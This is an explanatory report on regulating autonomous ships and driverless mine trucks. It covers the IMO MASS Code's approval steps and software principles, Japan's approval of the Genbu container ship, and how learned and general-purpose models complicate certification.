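# Regulating autonomous ships and driverless mine trucks when the software is a general-purpose learned model

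## How do driverless ships and mine trucks work, and what would a general-purpose learned model change?

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) can operate, to varying degrees, independently of human interaction. The equivalent in open-pit mines is the autonomous haulage system, which consists of driverless trucks and the central software, maps and radio network that direct them. In both cases a very heavy machine moves with nobody at the controls, and a public authority has to decide whether to allow it. That authority is the flag state (the country of registration) for a ship and usually the mine safety regulator for a truck. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, which is not yet mandatory.

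Regulators in both sectors want a written description of the conditions in which the system may operate, a qualified person who can take over, tests before approval and reports after accidents. These measures suit software that follows rules engineers wrote, but they may suit a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on data, less well. The hardest case is a general-purpose learned model, which one developer trains on broad data for many tasks and another adapts to steer or direct a machine. The models behind chatbots are the familiar example.

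### Fleets in 2026

Mining is far ahead of shipping in driverless operation. The Japanese equipment maker Komatsu began selling a driverless haulage system in 2008 and in April 2026 commissioned its 1,000th driverless "ultra-class" truck, which carries 290 tonnes (Nordqvist, *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do on public roads*, 2026). Rio Tinto runs about 90% of the haul trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia without drivers. At Roy Hill, another Australian iron ore mine, the owner and the equipment firm Epiroc have moved more than 500 million tonnes with 78 trucks converted to run without drivers (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026).

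Chinese suppliers now report the largest fleets. CiDi had more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines in July 2026, and Pitts, in the mining publication Skillings, gives a newer company count of more than 1,900 trucks at nearly 40 mines. Langford reports that CiDi's rival EACON has more than 3,500 trucks, over 1,500 of them battery-electric, but Skillings cautions that EACON's figures are the company's own and have not been independently audited. Skillings also lists more than 300 trucks for the manufacturer SANY. A combined total would mean little because the trucks differ so much in size. One of EACON's models carries 136 tonnes, less than half the load of Komatsu's largest. Nordqvist cites a Reuters report that roughly 10% of mining trucks in China are now driverless.

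Shipping has nothing comparable. Most recent products assist a crew that is still on the bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. The Korean firm Avikus sells one such product, which HD Hyundai fits as standard on new ships. It has type approval from DNV, a classification society (a technical body that writes ship standards and often certifies ships). In June 2026 Avikus, the shipowner Polaris and the American classification society ABS began studying a "conditional unmanned bridge" for a 325,000-tonne ore carrier, which would leave the bridge empty during quiet stretches of open ocean. Avikus's co-chief executive expects this to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code. The most advanced commercial prospect is therefore a bridge that is unmanned only part of the time, and it is still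 being studied. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026), by an ABS vice president, likewise describes attention shifting from fully unmanned ships to supervised ones.

### One decision at sea

Suppose an autonomous ship and another ship approach each other almost head-on. The autonomous ship's radar measures the other ship's range and bearing. The other ship also broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed over a radio system called AIS. Software merges the radar and AIS data into a track, a running estimate of where the other ship is and how fast it is moving. Satellite positioning gives the autonomous ship its own position and speed.

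Cameras capture information that radar and AIS miss. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes two common methods for interpreting the images. One network marks which parts of the image are water, and another finds objects and assigns each to a category such as "vessel". Both are learned models, and the object detectors recognise only a narrow list of categories.

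Next comes prediction. The simplest method assumes that both ships hold course and speed. Let **p** be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and **v** one's own velocity minus the other's. The time to the closest point of approach and the distance at that moment are then

t* = (**p** · **v**) / |**v**|²  and  d* = |**p** − t***v**|.

If the other ship is 4 nautical miles ahead and 0.2 nautical miles to one side, and each makes 10 knots towards the other, the gap closes at 20 knots. The ships are closest after 12 minutes, when they pass 0.2 nautical miles (about 370 metres) apart, which is uncomfortably close for large ships.

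The collision regulations, known as the COLREGs, now determine the manoeuvre: in a head-on meeting each ship turns to starboard. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, a team from Texas A&M University and ABS, show how to program this without any learning in the planner. Their planner reacts when both the time and the distance of closest approach fall below set thresholds. It treats every possible velocity as a point on a plane and marks off a cone of velocities that would end in a collision. The cone has a left and a right edge, and the collision rules determine which edge the ship must pass. Everything on the wrong side is out of bounds. Among the velocities that remain, the planner picks the one closest to the velocity the ship wanted in the first place:

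minimise |**v** − **v**ref| subject to A**v** ≤ b,

where **v** is now the ship's own velocity, **v**ref is the wanted one, and each row of A and b encodes one limit: another vessel, a turning rule or the top speed. Discs laid over the chart keep the ship out of shallow water in the same way. Uncertainty about the other ship's position or speed makes the cone wider. If no velocity satisfies all the limits, the planner commands a stop. The ship's controller then changes course and speed gradually, because a large hull cannot do otherwise. The team has shown all this in simulation.

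The hard part is translating the COLREGs into software, because they were written for people and use phrases like "in ample time". *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) calls verifying that algorithms apply them reliably a major safety challenge. Some researchers assign numerical grades to the vague terms, so that distance and relative speed yield an instruction such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid". *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (November 2026), a review, still lists interpreting and formalising the rules among the continuing problems. A hand-written planner therefore contains an engineer's interpretation of the rules, but a surveyor can find the threshold the engineer chose and challenge it.

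### One decision in a mine

A haul truck's decisions start with an assignment from dispatch software, which sends it to a shovel. In most working mines, each truck stays paired with a fixed shovel, and dispatch software that learns its own policy is still largely a research subject, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-inspired Adaptive Direct Policy Guidance for Truck Dispatching* (2025).

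According to Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system*, the truck carries a detailed map of haul roads, loading areas and dumps. It locates itself by satellite and follows a lane on that map. It needs permission from the central system before it enters a stretch of road. In Hitachi's example, two roads merge and truck A already has permission for the junction, so the system refuses truck B and the two cannot meet there. Railway signalling works in much the same way. In Hitachi's design, people still drive the excavators and support vehicles, which use satellite receivers and radios to report their positions to the central system.

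Radar and laser sensors detect obstacles that the map and the permissions don't account for. Each Komatsu truck has a protective perimeter and stops immediately when an object or vehicle comes too close. *Autonomous Mining Trucks Approach Milestone*, in Construction Equipment, describes a reporter seeing this at a demonstration. The truck can stop without the software identifying the object, so a fallen rock and a parked pickup can produce the same response.

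That makes the problem much simpler for mine trucks than for ships. Ships have great inertia, and Christensen and colleagues point out that stopping to wait for a human is not always possible and can add to the danger. Nordqvist stresses that mines have a second advantage because the operator owns the roads, writes the traffic rules and controls who enters. Much of a driverless truck's safety therefore comes from the site around it, through access rules for the autonomous area, the part of the mine reserved for driverless machines.

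### Four designs

Driverless ships and mine trucks can use learned software to very different degrees. The table sorts the possibilities by how much of the processing between sensors and steering is learned. Its entries are partly a judgement, because readers can't tell from "AI navigation" on a product sheet which components the supplier trained.

| Design | Ships | Mine haul trucks | Road vehicles |
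|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules throughout | Commercial for autopilots and collision alarms; full collision avoidance mostly in research | Commercial, the established design | Commercial in simple driver aids |
| Learned component, usually perception, inside written rules | Commercial as help for a crew; trials on small ferries | Probably commercial at newer suppliers | Commercial |
| One learned model from sensors to steering | Papers | Papers, with tests in simulation | Reportedly in production cars |
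| General-purpose learned model adapted to the task | Papers and one small harbour trial | No known trial | Papers; reportedly entering production cars |

For mine trucks the best recent example of a single learned model is the work of Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *UnsDrive*, two of whom work at the Beijing company Waytous. They note that existing methods for driving off paved roads are still mostly modular, with separate programs for perception and planning. UnsDrive replaces these with one network that takes in camera images, laser scans and a target point and produces a path. The difficulty in a pit is unseen ground, behind a stockpile or inside a dust cloud. UnsDrive divides space into small cells and counts in how many of the last N laser scans each cell was visible. If that number is n, the cell's probability of being "unknown" is 1 − n/N, so a cell visible in two scans out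 of five counts as 60% unknown. The risk at each point of a proposed path is

r = P(blocked) + α · P(unknown),

with α between 0 and 1. Training penalises paths whose risk exceeds a tolerance. In operation the network proposes several paths, scores each for quality, obstacles and unseen ground, and takes the highest score.

UnsDrive beat methods adapted from city driving in a simulator that the team built from drone surveys of mines. For a regulator, though, the more useful comparison is with Patil and colleagues' ship planner, which excludes forbidden velocities from its options. UnsDrive only penalizes a dangerous path, so it could in principle still choose one with a high enough quality score.

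Road vehicles have gone furthest in adopting learned models. *MindVLA-U1* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from modular systems to single networks and then to vision-language-action models, which take in images and words and output movements. *OpenDriveVLA* (2025) builds such a model for driving on freely available vision-language models. Its planning was tested "open-loop", meaning that researchers compared its proposed paths with recorded driving and no car acted on them. GII Research, a seller of market research, puts the main rollout of single-network and vision-language-action systems in commercial cars in 2025 and 2026. This is thin evidence, and it does not establish how much control those models have.

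At sea, language models have so far had mostly peripheral uses. *AIS-LLM* (2025) predicts ship tracks and collision risk from AIS data, with an average position error of 0.43 nautical miles. It is intended for traffic monitoring and may be accurate enough to help there, but its average error is more than twice the passing distance in the head-on example above. Two papers from September 2026, *RiverVLN* (2026) and *Language-Grounded Semantic Target Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2026), address language-guided navigation for small unmanned craft.

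### A general-purpose model on a ferry

The nearest thing to a real trial is the harbour experiment by Christensen and colleagues, most of them at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They make a good argument for a general-purpose model. Ordinary ship software works with geometry, so it can measure the distance to a buoy but can't recognise that a blue and white flag on the buoy means divers are in the water. A vision-language model trained on internet data might recognise what the flag means.

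The team gave the model a narrow job. When an alert signals something unusual, software draws up to 15 short, straight paths across open water on the camera image. The model picks one or chooses to hold position. The vessel also holds position if the model gives an invalid answer or times out, and a remote operator can take over with a joystick at any moment. Most of this is conventional engineering around a learned component, but the water filter that decides which paths are eligible is also a learned model.

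The researchers first tested how well commercial models described 40 harbour scenes, ten each of diver flags, people overboard, fires and warning signs. They added the fires and signs with image-generation software. Another language model graded the descriptions. The best system scored 0.87 out of 1 but took up to a minute, while faster ones reached 0.83 in under ten seconds. Choosing a path was harder. The best model chose one that human raters found acceptable in 68% of scenes, compared with 50% for always going to starboard and 45% for always holding position. With 40 scenes, the margins of error on these figures overlap. In one-minute simulations of the ten fire scenes, the model's choices took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer.

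Five runs followed on a research ferry, with a diver flag in the water. The sequence from alert to human takeover worked, but a person raised the alert by hand and the model took about 30 seconds to answer, during which a ship at 10 knots travels about 150 metres. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones may well be faster and better. The experiment is a proof of concept, as the paper says, and it provides no failure rate on which an approval could be based.

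### What would change

Four properties of general-purpose learned models bear on how a regulator can approve them. Smaller learned models share the first three to some extent.

A general-purpose learned model has no written specification of its behaviour. In the planner by Patil and colleagues, a reader can see when the ship will react and which way it will turn. The ferry model had written instructions, including one to hold position when uncertain, but they don't determine what the model will count as uncertain. Christensen and colleagues write that a model's region of competence is "implicit in its training data". That makes it difficult to define an operational design domain, the statement of the conditions in which a system is designed to work.

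A ship's officer has no specification either, and flag states license officers on the strength of an examination and some sea time. This works because human abilities go together in familiar ways. An officer who can recognise a burning boat and read a keep-out sign can almost certainly learn to recognise a diver flag. That assumption does not hold for learned models, because their failures do not follow human categories. In the harbour tests, 64% of the answers about diver flags fell into the worst quarter of all scores, compared with 1% of the answers about fires. Some models mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy. Worse, some answers recommended slowing down and keeping clear without identifying the hazard, and an examiner who read only the recommendation would have passed them. The researchers suspect that the flag is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data, but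 a person would not have guessed in advance that it would be the hard case.

Retraining can change behaviour that the developer did not mean to change. If an engineer raises the distance threshold in a written planner, the ship reacts to more encounters but still turns the same way. UnsDrive's training adjusts perception, path generation and scoring together, so extra data on dust could also change the paths it chooses on a clear day. Developers will still want to retrain. Christensen and colleagues propose turning each operator takeover into training data, which is a sensible way to improve the system but would soon make the approved version out of date. They also accessed their models through the suppliers' interfaces, and an operator who does the same may not control when the model changes.

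Finally, one model can be used in many kinds of machine. *AerialVLA* (2026) describes a drone controller built on OpenVLA, a general robot model that contains Meta's language model Llama 2. A weakness in such a base model could appear in drones, ferries and trucks at once, under regulators who do not normally share information. A good record in one machine may carry over less easily. *nuTruck* (2026) cites a finding that UniAD, a learned driving model, did worse on a truck than on a passenger car when researchers compared its planned paths with recorded driving. UniAD is built only for driving, and a truck is much more like a car than a ship is.

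## What does the international code for autonomous ships require?

IMO (2026) adopted the MASS Code in May as resolution MSC.595(111) and invited governments to put it into effect from 1 July. It has 24 chapters, a set of model certificates and two annexes, and nearly every provision contains the word "should". Until a mandatory version enters into force, which IMO plans for January 2032, a flag state may follow the Code, adapt it or decline to apply it. The voluntary text already matters because IMO intends to base the mandatory version on it.

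### Which ships it covers

The Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main ship safety convention, and to their remote operations centres (ROCs), the sites away from a ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. It does not apply to passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships on non-commercial service. The research ferry in Christensen and colleagues' harbour trial would therefore not be covered if it became a passenger service. IMO invites governments to extend the Code "as far as practicable" to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage.

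The flag state, which the Code calls the Administration, must also decide that the ordinary rules are impracticable or insufficient for the ship in question. According to the preamble, a ship is autonomous only if the technology augments or replaces something that the crew on board would otherwise do, so more automation is not enough by itself. A system that only advises the officer of the watch on collision avoidance arguably augments the officer's work, so one flag state could apply the Code to a product when another would not. Most products on sale today assist a crew, so the flag state's discretion probably determines whether most learned navigation software comes under the Code.

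Where the Code applies, it applies to each autonomous function separately. A fully crewed ship on which only collision avoidance runs autonomously should meet the Code for that function. The Code would apply in the same way to the ore carrier that Avikus, Polaris and ABS are studying, whose bridge would be empty for part of the voyage. Ships under the Code have no privilege over conventional ships and must also follow the COLREGs.

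### Goals instead of specifications

Part III of the Code uses goal-based rules, which fix the result a ship must achieve and leave the designer to choose the means. Each chapter has a goal, functional requirements that serve the goal, and, in many cases, "expected performances" that show what meeting a requirement would look like. In the navigation chapter, the goal is to provide for safe navigation. One functional requirement is that the ship has a means of taking action under the COLREGs to avoid collisions and groundings. The expected performances are that decisions to change course or speed are timely, within safe operating limits and based on an assessment of the risk, and that the manoeuvre does not create some other intolerable danger.

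These requirements include no specific distance or time. In Patil and colleagues' planner, an engineer chose the thresholds of closest approach at which the ship reacts. Under the Code, the submitter, the company that applies for approval, makes that choice and is expected to justify it.

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) calls Parts I and II of the code "prescriptive" and only Part III goal-based. But Part II consists largely of principles. One of its few numbers is the 30 days for which a ship must keep its logged data. An annex with a model concept of operations suggests limiting traffic density to "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles" and leaves X for the submitter to fill in.

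The Code is also meant to be technology neutral, and one of its stated objectives is to avoid unintended barriers to novel technology. This was sensible because the negotiations took years, and nobody could have known at the start what kind of software would be steering ships by the time they finished. But a neutral rule doesn't help a surveyor decide what evidence to ask for when the software is of an unfamiliar kind.

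The Code's benchmark throughout is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". It applies this benchmark to both the approval criteria and the risk assessment, but does not quantify it. The definitions do not help much, since "intolerable risk" is defined as a level of risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable. In practice, the submitter and the flag state agree on evaluation criteria for each ship.

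A rough calculation shows why they can't just compare accident rates. Imagine that conventional ships of some type have one serious navigational accident per 100 ship-years (an invented figure). If accidents happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T ship-years is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that an autonomous ship is no worse than λ = 0.01, the operator needs

e^(−0.01T) ≤ 0.05, so T ≈ 300 ship-years

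without a single accident. No first ship of its kind will have that record. The approval therefore has to rest on an argument that the design is equivalent, and the Code duly follows IMO's existing guidelines for approving "alternatives and equivalents". When software follows written rules, much of the argument can come from reading the rules. With a learned model far more of the weight falls on tests, and there will never be as many tests as one would like.

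### From the concept of operations to the contingency plan

The Code describes an autonomous ship through a concept of operations (ConOps), a document that sets out what the ship is for, how it works and who or what performs each task. The ConOps contains the operational envelope (OE), which gives the capabilities and limits of the whole ship. The OE includes the operational design domain (ODD) of each relevant system, which covers internal events, such as a failed component, as well as weather and geography.

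Three more terms describe what happens when conditions move outside those limits. The table applies all six terms to an imaginary small container ship, with invented numbers.

| Term | What it applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | The whole project | Software keeps the navigational watch in open water; a remote operator takes the ship in and out of port |
| Operational envelope | The whole ship | Visibility of at least 1 nautical mile, waves up to 3 metres |
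| Operational design domain | One system | Camera detection works in visibility of at least 2 nautical miles |
| Degraded state | A system outside its ODD, the ship still inside its OE | Visibility falls to 1.5 nautical miles; the ship continues on radar and AIS |
| Fallback state | A ship that cannot stay inside its OE | Visibility falls to half a mile; the ship slows, holds position and alerts the operator |
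| Contingency plan | A ship that has gone beyond its fallback state | A current carries the ship towards a shoal; the operator drops the anchor and calls a tug |

The arrangement suits equipment that fails in known ways. A single system can leave its ODD without forcing the whole ship into a fallback state, and a designer can add backups at the level where they are cheapest. Fallback states need their own risk assessment, because a ship that stops in a shipping lane may be in more danger than one that keeps going. Depending on that assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

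These layers depend on detecting that a limit has been crossed. IMO expects each autonomous system to detect whether it is inside its ODD. That is easy for fog, which a visibility sensor can measure. But a camera model that mistakes a diver flag for an ordinary buoy is still inside every written limit, so none of the layers would respond. The fallback states are similarly limited to failures or conditions "identified at the design stage".

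The Code also seems to use two terms for the same condition. In the chapter on operational context, a ship that carries on with one system out of action is in a degraded state. In the chapter on system design, continuing at a reduced level of performance is a "fallback state". A submitter has to enter every fallback state and its conditions of entry in the ship's official record, so it would help if IMO clarified whether the terms differ before the Code becomes mandatory.

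### Five approval steps

The approval process runs from the first design to the ship's working life. The submitter prepares the documents and the flag state reviews them.

| Step | Main documents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | ConOps, high-level risk assessment, first draft of the approval basis | Find the safety-critical functions early |
| 2. Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, task allocation summary, regulatory gap analysis, verification and validation plan | Settle performance criteria that tests can check |
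| 3. Testing, simulation and other verification | Test procedures and reports | Carry out the plan |
| 4. Final approval | Final design documents, summary of the case for equivalence | Show that the ship meets the approval basis |
| 5. Operation | Revised documents if the concept, assumptions or conditions change | Keep the agreed level of safety |

The approval basis is in effect the list of requirements the submitter and the flag state have agreed the ship must meet. It grows with each round of design. The task allocation summary shows which tasks fall to people and which to machines in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, in enough detail for the flag state to judge the operators' workload. The regulatory gap analysis lists every departure from the ordinary rules. Steps in the process may overlap, and a flag state may accept a different process.

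By the end of Step 2, before testing begins, the design should be clear enough for the parties to set performance criteria. This is harder to achieve with learned software. An engineer who has written a collision-avoidance planner already knows what it will do and tests it to check that the program matches the intention, whereas the developer of a learned model finds out what it does by testing it. The Code allows for this by letting test results feed back into the design documents, the approval basis and the test plan. But a flag state that gives preliminary approval to a learned design knows much less about what the system will do than it would with a written one.

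The verification and validation plan should cover "incorrect and unexpected inputs", among other things. A tester can list most of the ways a position report might be wrong, such as being late, missing or out of range, but nobody can list the ways a camera image might be unexpected. Simulation can supply many cases, and the Code recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale test. However, simulation-based testing should not replace full-scale testing.

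The chapter on risk assessment is probably more useful to a cautious regulator than the chapter on software. It covers systemic failures, which the Code defines as arising from flaws in a system's structure, including unforeseen interactions, as well as from broken parts. That definition fits a learned model that misreads a flag while every component is working. In STPA, one of the methods IMO refers to, an analyst first identifies which control actions would be unsafe and then looks for ways they could occur. The analyst can do this without knowing how the model works inside.

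Under the same chapter, protection should consist mainly of "independent mitigation layers", in proportion to the risk. A flag state could reasonably cite this to require a separate safeguard around a learned model. A second copy of the same model would be a poor safeguard, since both copies would make the same error, such as misreading a flag.

### Certificates

A ship and its remote operations centre receive separate certificates. The flag state, or an organisation it recognises (usually a classification society), issues the ship's MASS Safety Certificate after a survey. The accompanying Record contains a description of the ConOps, the survey requirements, the task allocation summary, the regulatory gap analysis and the list of approved centres.

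A centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, and these may come from several flag states. The centre's own Record sets out the restrictions on its operation and the performance of its communications. If the centre loses a certificate, the flag state should review how that affects the ship. A certificate also lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new flag state should issue its own only when fully satisfied that the ship complies.

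Surveyors return for annual, intermediate and renewal surveys, on the same cycle as for a conventional ship. They may carry out an additional survey after a major modification, which can include a software update.

The forms, however, have no field for the software version. The part of the ship's Record that deals with key systems has columns for the function, the system and a description, and the certificate has a line for the date of any major modification. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members carry out many of these surveys, had raised the issue when it commented on the draft forms in April. Its *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) includes a passage headed "Software version" that goes through the places where the draft Code refers to software. A flag state can still write the version into the description column, and for a learned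 model it should, because two versions with the same name and purpose may behave differently.

A flag state can issue provisional certificates to the ship and the centre for trials at sea. It may do so before the full-scale test if the individual systems have passed their own tests and it has accepted the results of any simulation. The certificates limit the trial to a stated area and period. The operator should also add protection during the trial, such as using a different mode of operation from the one planned for the finished ship. Keeping a crew on board would be the obvious choice.

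Provisional certificates may be the most valuable part of the Code for learned software, because they give a flag state a lawful way to gather evidence in a small, known area before it approves wider operation. According to IMO, some delegations were unsure before adoption whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue them. The adopted text gives the job to the flag state but leaves the coastal state's role open. Another delegation had reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters, so a ship with a provisional certificate will probably still need the coastal state's consent to test there.

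### The clauses a learned model must meet

IMO defines "autonomous" as a property of processes or equipment that are "designed and verified" to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. Verification means testing and evaluating a system to prove that it meets its technical requirements at a particular stage of development. Software that steers a ship without human intervention therefore does not count as autonomous under the Code if nobody has verified it.

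Nobody designed a general-purpose model to steer ships, but a supplier could reasonably reply that the definition refers to processes or equipment "in a MASS system", so the requirement to design and verify applies to the whole system. The research ferry's system included a filter that offered only paths across open water and a rule that the vessel held position if the model timed out. An engineer can write testable requirements for the rule and could at least measure the filter's performance. The supplier's reply works well while the model has a narrow job. As more of the manoeuvre depends on the model, requirements for the surrounding software cover less of it, and someone has to write a testable requirement for the model's own judgement.

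Chapter 10 gives eight principles for all software on the ship or supporting its functions. The first is proportionality, which includes having an "explicit and well-defined" ODD and staying within the uses set out in the ConOps. A company that adapts a general-purpose model can write down such a domain, but the model's abilities may not match it.

The transparency principle looks like the hardest to satisfy. Software, including every process by which it makes decisions, should be "transparent and explainable" throughout its working life. Read strictly, that means someone must be able to explain every decision. A large neural network would fail this test, but Patil and colleagues' planner would pass because a surveyor can trace a turn to a threshold and a cone of forbidden velocities.

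The clause can also be read more leniently. Under its next sentence, relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how its developers made it and how it operates, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. On that reading, good documentation and training could be enough. Flag states will probably settle on the lenient reading, because the strict one would also rule out the learned object detectors already common in systems that help a crew keep a lookout. Even then, the words "data sources" are a problem for a general-purpose model, because the company that adapts the model often doesn't know what its developer trained it on.

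Unlike older networks, language models can give reasons for a decision in plain words. A surveyor should be careful about accepting those reasons as the explanation the clause calls for. Some of the harbour answers gave sound advice without identifying the diver flag, and an investigator could not have learned from them how the system would treat another one.

Under the Code, robustness means performing consistently with the intended objectives, in a stable and resilient way, in a variety of circumstances. The developer should test for it throughout the software's life cycle, within its domain of use. The Code sets no measure of consistency and no minimum number of circumstances. With hand-written software, a tester can often infer from a few cases how it will behave in the cases between them, because the same rule covers them all. The gap between the results for diver flags and fires in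 the harbour tests is a reason not to make this inference with a learned model.

Under the last principle, which is a single sentence, software should be "designed and developed to prevent unintended bias". The Code doesn't define bias, and the clause's use is less obvious at sea than in hiring or lending. If a developer trained a detector mostly on images from large commercial ports, for example, it might pick out steel cargo ships more reliably than small wooden fishing boats, which would put the people in those boats at risk. But taken literally, the requirement to "prevent" bias can't be met, because every training set favours something. A flag state would do better to ask for detection rates by type of vessel and decide whether the worst of them is acceptable.

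The remaining principles are reliability over the life of the software, safety and security, accountability, and controls that let people understand and override what the software does. A footnote lists eight standards, guidelines or groups of standards that a submitter may use to show compliance, including IEC 61508 on the functional safety of electronic systems and the classification societies' requirements for computer-based systems. None of the titles mentions learned software, so a submitter with a neural network must look elsewhere for methods of satisfying the principles.

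### Why the Code never mentions artificial intelligence

The Code does not use the terms "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". However, IMO presented it as supporting the safe integration of "AI-enabled and remotely operated commercial ships" in the press release announcing it, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The committee's report does not explain the difference. Its section on autonomous ships mentions AI once, in connection with a South Korean information paper on AI-based support for shipboard maintenance.

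Technology neutrality is the most likely reason. If the principles apply to all software, the drafters don't need to agree on what counts as AI, which has taken much time in other negotiations. But parts of chapter 10 read like AI policy without the term "AI". The transparency clause follows, almost word for word, one of the ethical principles for AI that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020, with "autonomous capabilities" in place of "AI capabilities". The clause on safety and security closely resembles a sentence in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. That would explain why a ship safety code contains a rule about unintended bias, which would be an odd requirement for a program that compares distances. The drafters probably had learned models in mind and chose not to name them.

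The definition of an "agent" went through a similar change. IACS's *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024) proposed to define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. IACS took this definition from Russell and Norvig's standard university textbook on AI. The Code adopted a plainer definition, under which an agent is a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions". Software may therefore supervise other software, so a ship could use a runtime monitor, a simpler and separate system that watches a controller and can limit or replace its commands. The Code still requires a human master to be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation.

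The European Commission thinks a general framework is not enough. Its *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026), a draft written for the May meeting on behalf of the EU's member states, proposes that IMO develop performance standards for AI in navigation and communication equipment. The standards would apply only where a failure could endanger people, property or the environment. The Commission argues that machine learning often derives its outputs from statistical patterns, so a system can be very reliable in the situations it was trained on and then fail in extreme weather, with a degraded sensor or when it meets a vessel of novel design. The risk depends on factors such as the quality of the data and the underlying model, which existing IMO standards do not address. Bodies that certify equipment must either turn applicants away or approve products on inconsistent criteria.

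The draft also predicts that the framework for autonomous ships will not provide "sufficient procedures" to assess the reliability, robustness or transparency of such systems. The adopted text supports this prediction, because Chapter 10 names most of the qualities on the Commission's list but contains no procedure for measuring any of them.

The Commission's proposal would also cover radar, electronic charts and collision warnings on ordinary crewed ships, where a flag state may decide that the MASS Code doesn't apply. Equipment standards would not be enough on their own, since a detector can meet its standard and still be wrong for a particular ship and route. The two approaches would fit together quite well, because evidence that equipment meets its standard could be used in approving the ship.

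### The timetable to 2032

According to IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, the organisation finished a review in May 2021 of how its safety treaties might apply to ships with different levels of automation. A year later, Cain and Orford (2022), in *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code*, reported a road map with a voluntary code due in the second half of 2024 and a mandatory one due to take effect on 1 January 2028. The voluntary code came about a year and a half late, and the IMO has postponed the mandatory one by four years.

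The committee agreed on the code's basic concepts well before the code was adopted. IACS (2026) dates the agreement on the operational envelope, the concept of operations and the modes of operation to June 2023. The models in the harbour trial dated from 2025, so the framework predates any practical experience with general-purpose models on vessels.

The next stage is an "experience-building phase", in which governments and industry report on how the voluntary Code works in practice. Under the road map, one workstream will collect data, another will analyse it, and a third will draft the mandatory code and the new SOLAS chapter XVI that will make it binding. Drafting should begin in 2028. IMO expects to adopt the mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

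Several delegations told the committee in May that these dates were unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that entry into force in 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption. The road map includes a later check on whether the code is mature enough. Given the record so far, 2032 looks like the earliest plausible date.

As of 5 December 2026, the experience-building phase has no framework, because the working group ran out of time in May. Japan wants a standard feedback form with three categories. South Korea suggests three stages, modelled on how IMO gathered experience with its ballast water convention. One Sea, an industry association for autonomous shipping, asks for standardised data collection and strict deadlines. The committee will take up the framework at its next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*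 (2026) lists for 14 to 18 December 2026.

Under the draft instructions for that session, the working group is to design the reporting template and choose its data fields. The instructions do not call for fields on whether a system is learned, which model it uses or which version was running. If the template leaves these out, flag states could report on ships' "collision avoidance systems" for years, and in 2030 IMO would still be unable to tell from the data whether learned software needs its own rules.

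## How do flag states and classification societies approve an actual ship?

Japan has published probably the fullest account of how a government approves an autonomous ship. It wrote its own rules while IMO was still negotiating the MASS Code, and its transport ministry had approved four ships by March 2026, two months before IMO adopted the Code. All four belong to MEGURI2040, a programme that the Nippon Foundation, a private grant-maker, launched partly because Japanese coastal shipping is short of crew. One is a passenger ferry, which the MASS Code does not cover.

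### Genbu, a container ship in Japan

The *Genbu* is 135 metres long, carries up to 700 standard containers and calls at six ports between Kobe and Tokyo. Its software follows a route, steers around other traffic, and docks and undocks the ship. Staff ashore can monitor the engines. According to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026), the classification society ClassNK certified the ship on 26 January 2026, the ministry passed it two days later and it entered regular service on 30 January.

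The ministry convened a study group in June 2024 and brought safety standards into effect a year later. *Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (Midorikawa, 2026) describes the ministry's four surveys, which take place at the design stage, before installation, on board and in operation. The applicant first submits a concept of operations, an operational design domain (ODD), a risk assessment and safety management documents. After the third survey, the ship receives a certificate as an "initial MASS", meaning that a person must intervene in every task the navigation system performs. It receives its full certificate only after a survey in real waters.

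The most developed test is for the planner that avoids collisions and groundings. The applicant simulates the planner's response to 84 basic encounters in open sea, 17 with one other ship and 67 with two. Further scenarios add shallows, fishing boats and shipping lanes, recreate the waters where the ship will sail, or are based on past accidents.

*Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)* (Kokubun, 2026) describes how experts judge a planner. A fast simulator produces an animation of each encounter and 13 measurements, such as the closest distance and the rate of turn. Several experts then decide together whether the planner passes, and they send unclear cases to a simulator that shows the view from the bridge. The experts must have handled ships of the same type in the area where the ship will operate. A planner fails if it breaks the traffic rules or manoeuvres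 dangerously, for example by trying to pass between two approaching ships or by crossing directly behind a fishing vessel that may be trawling.

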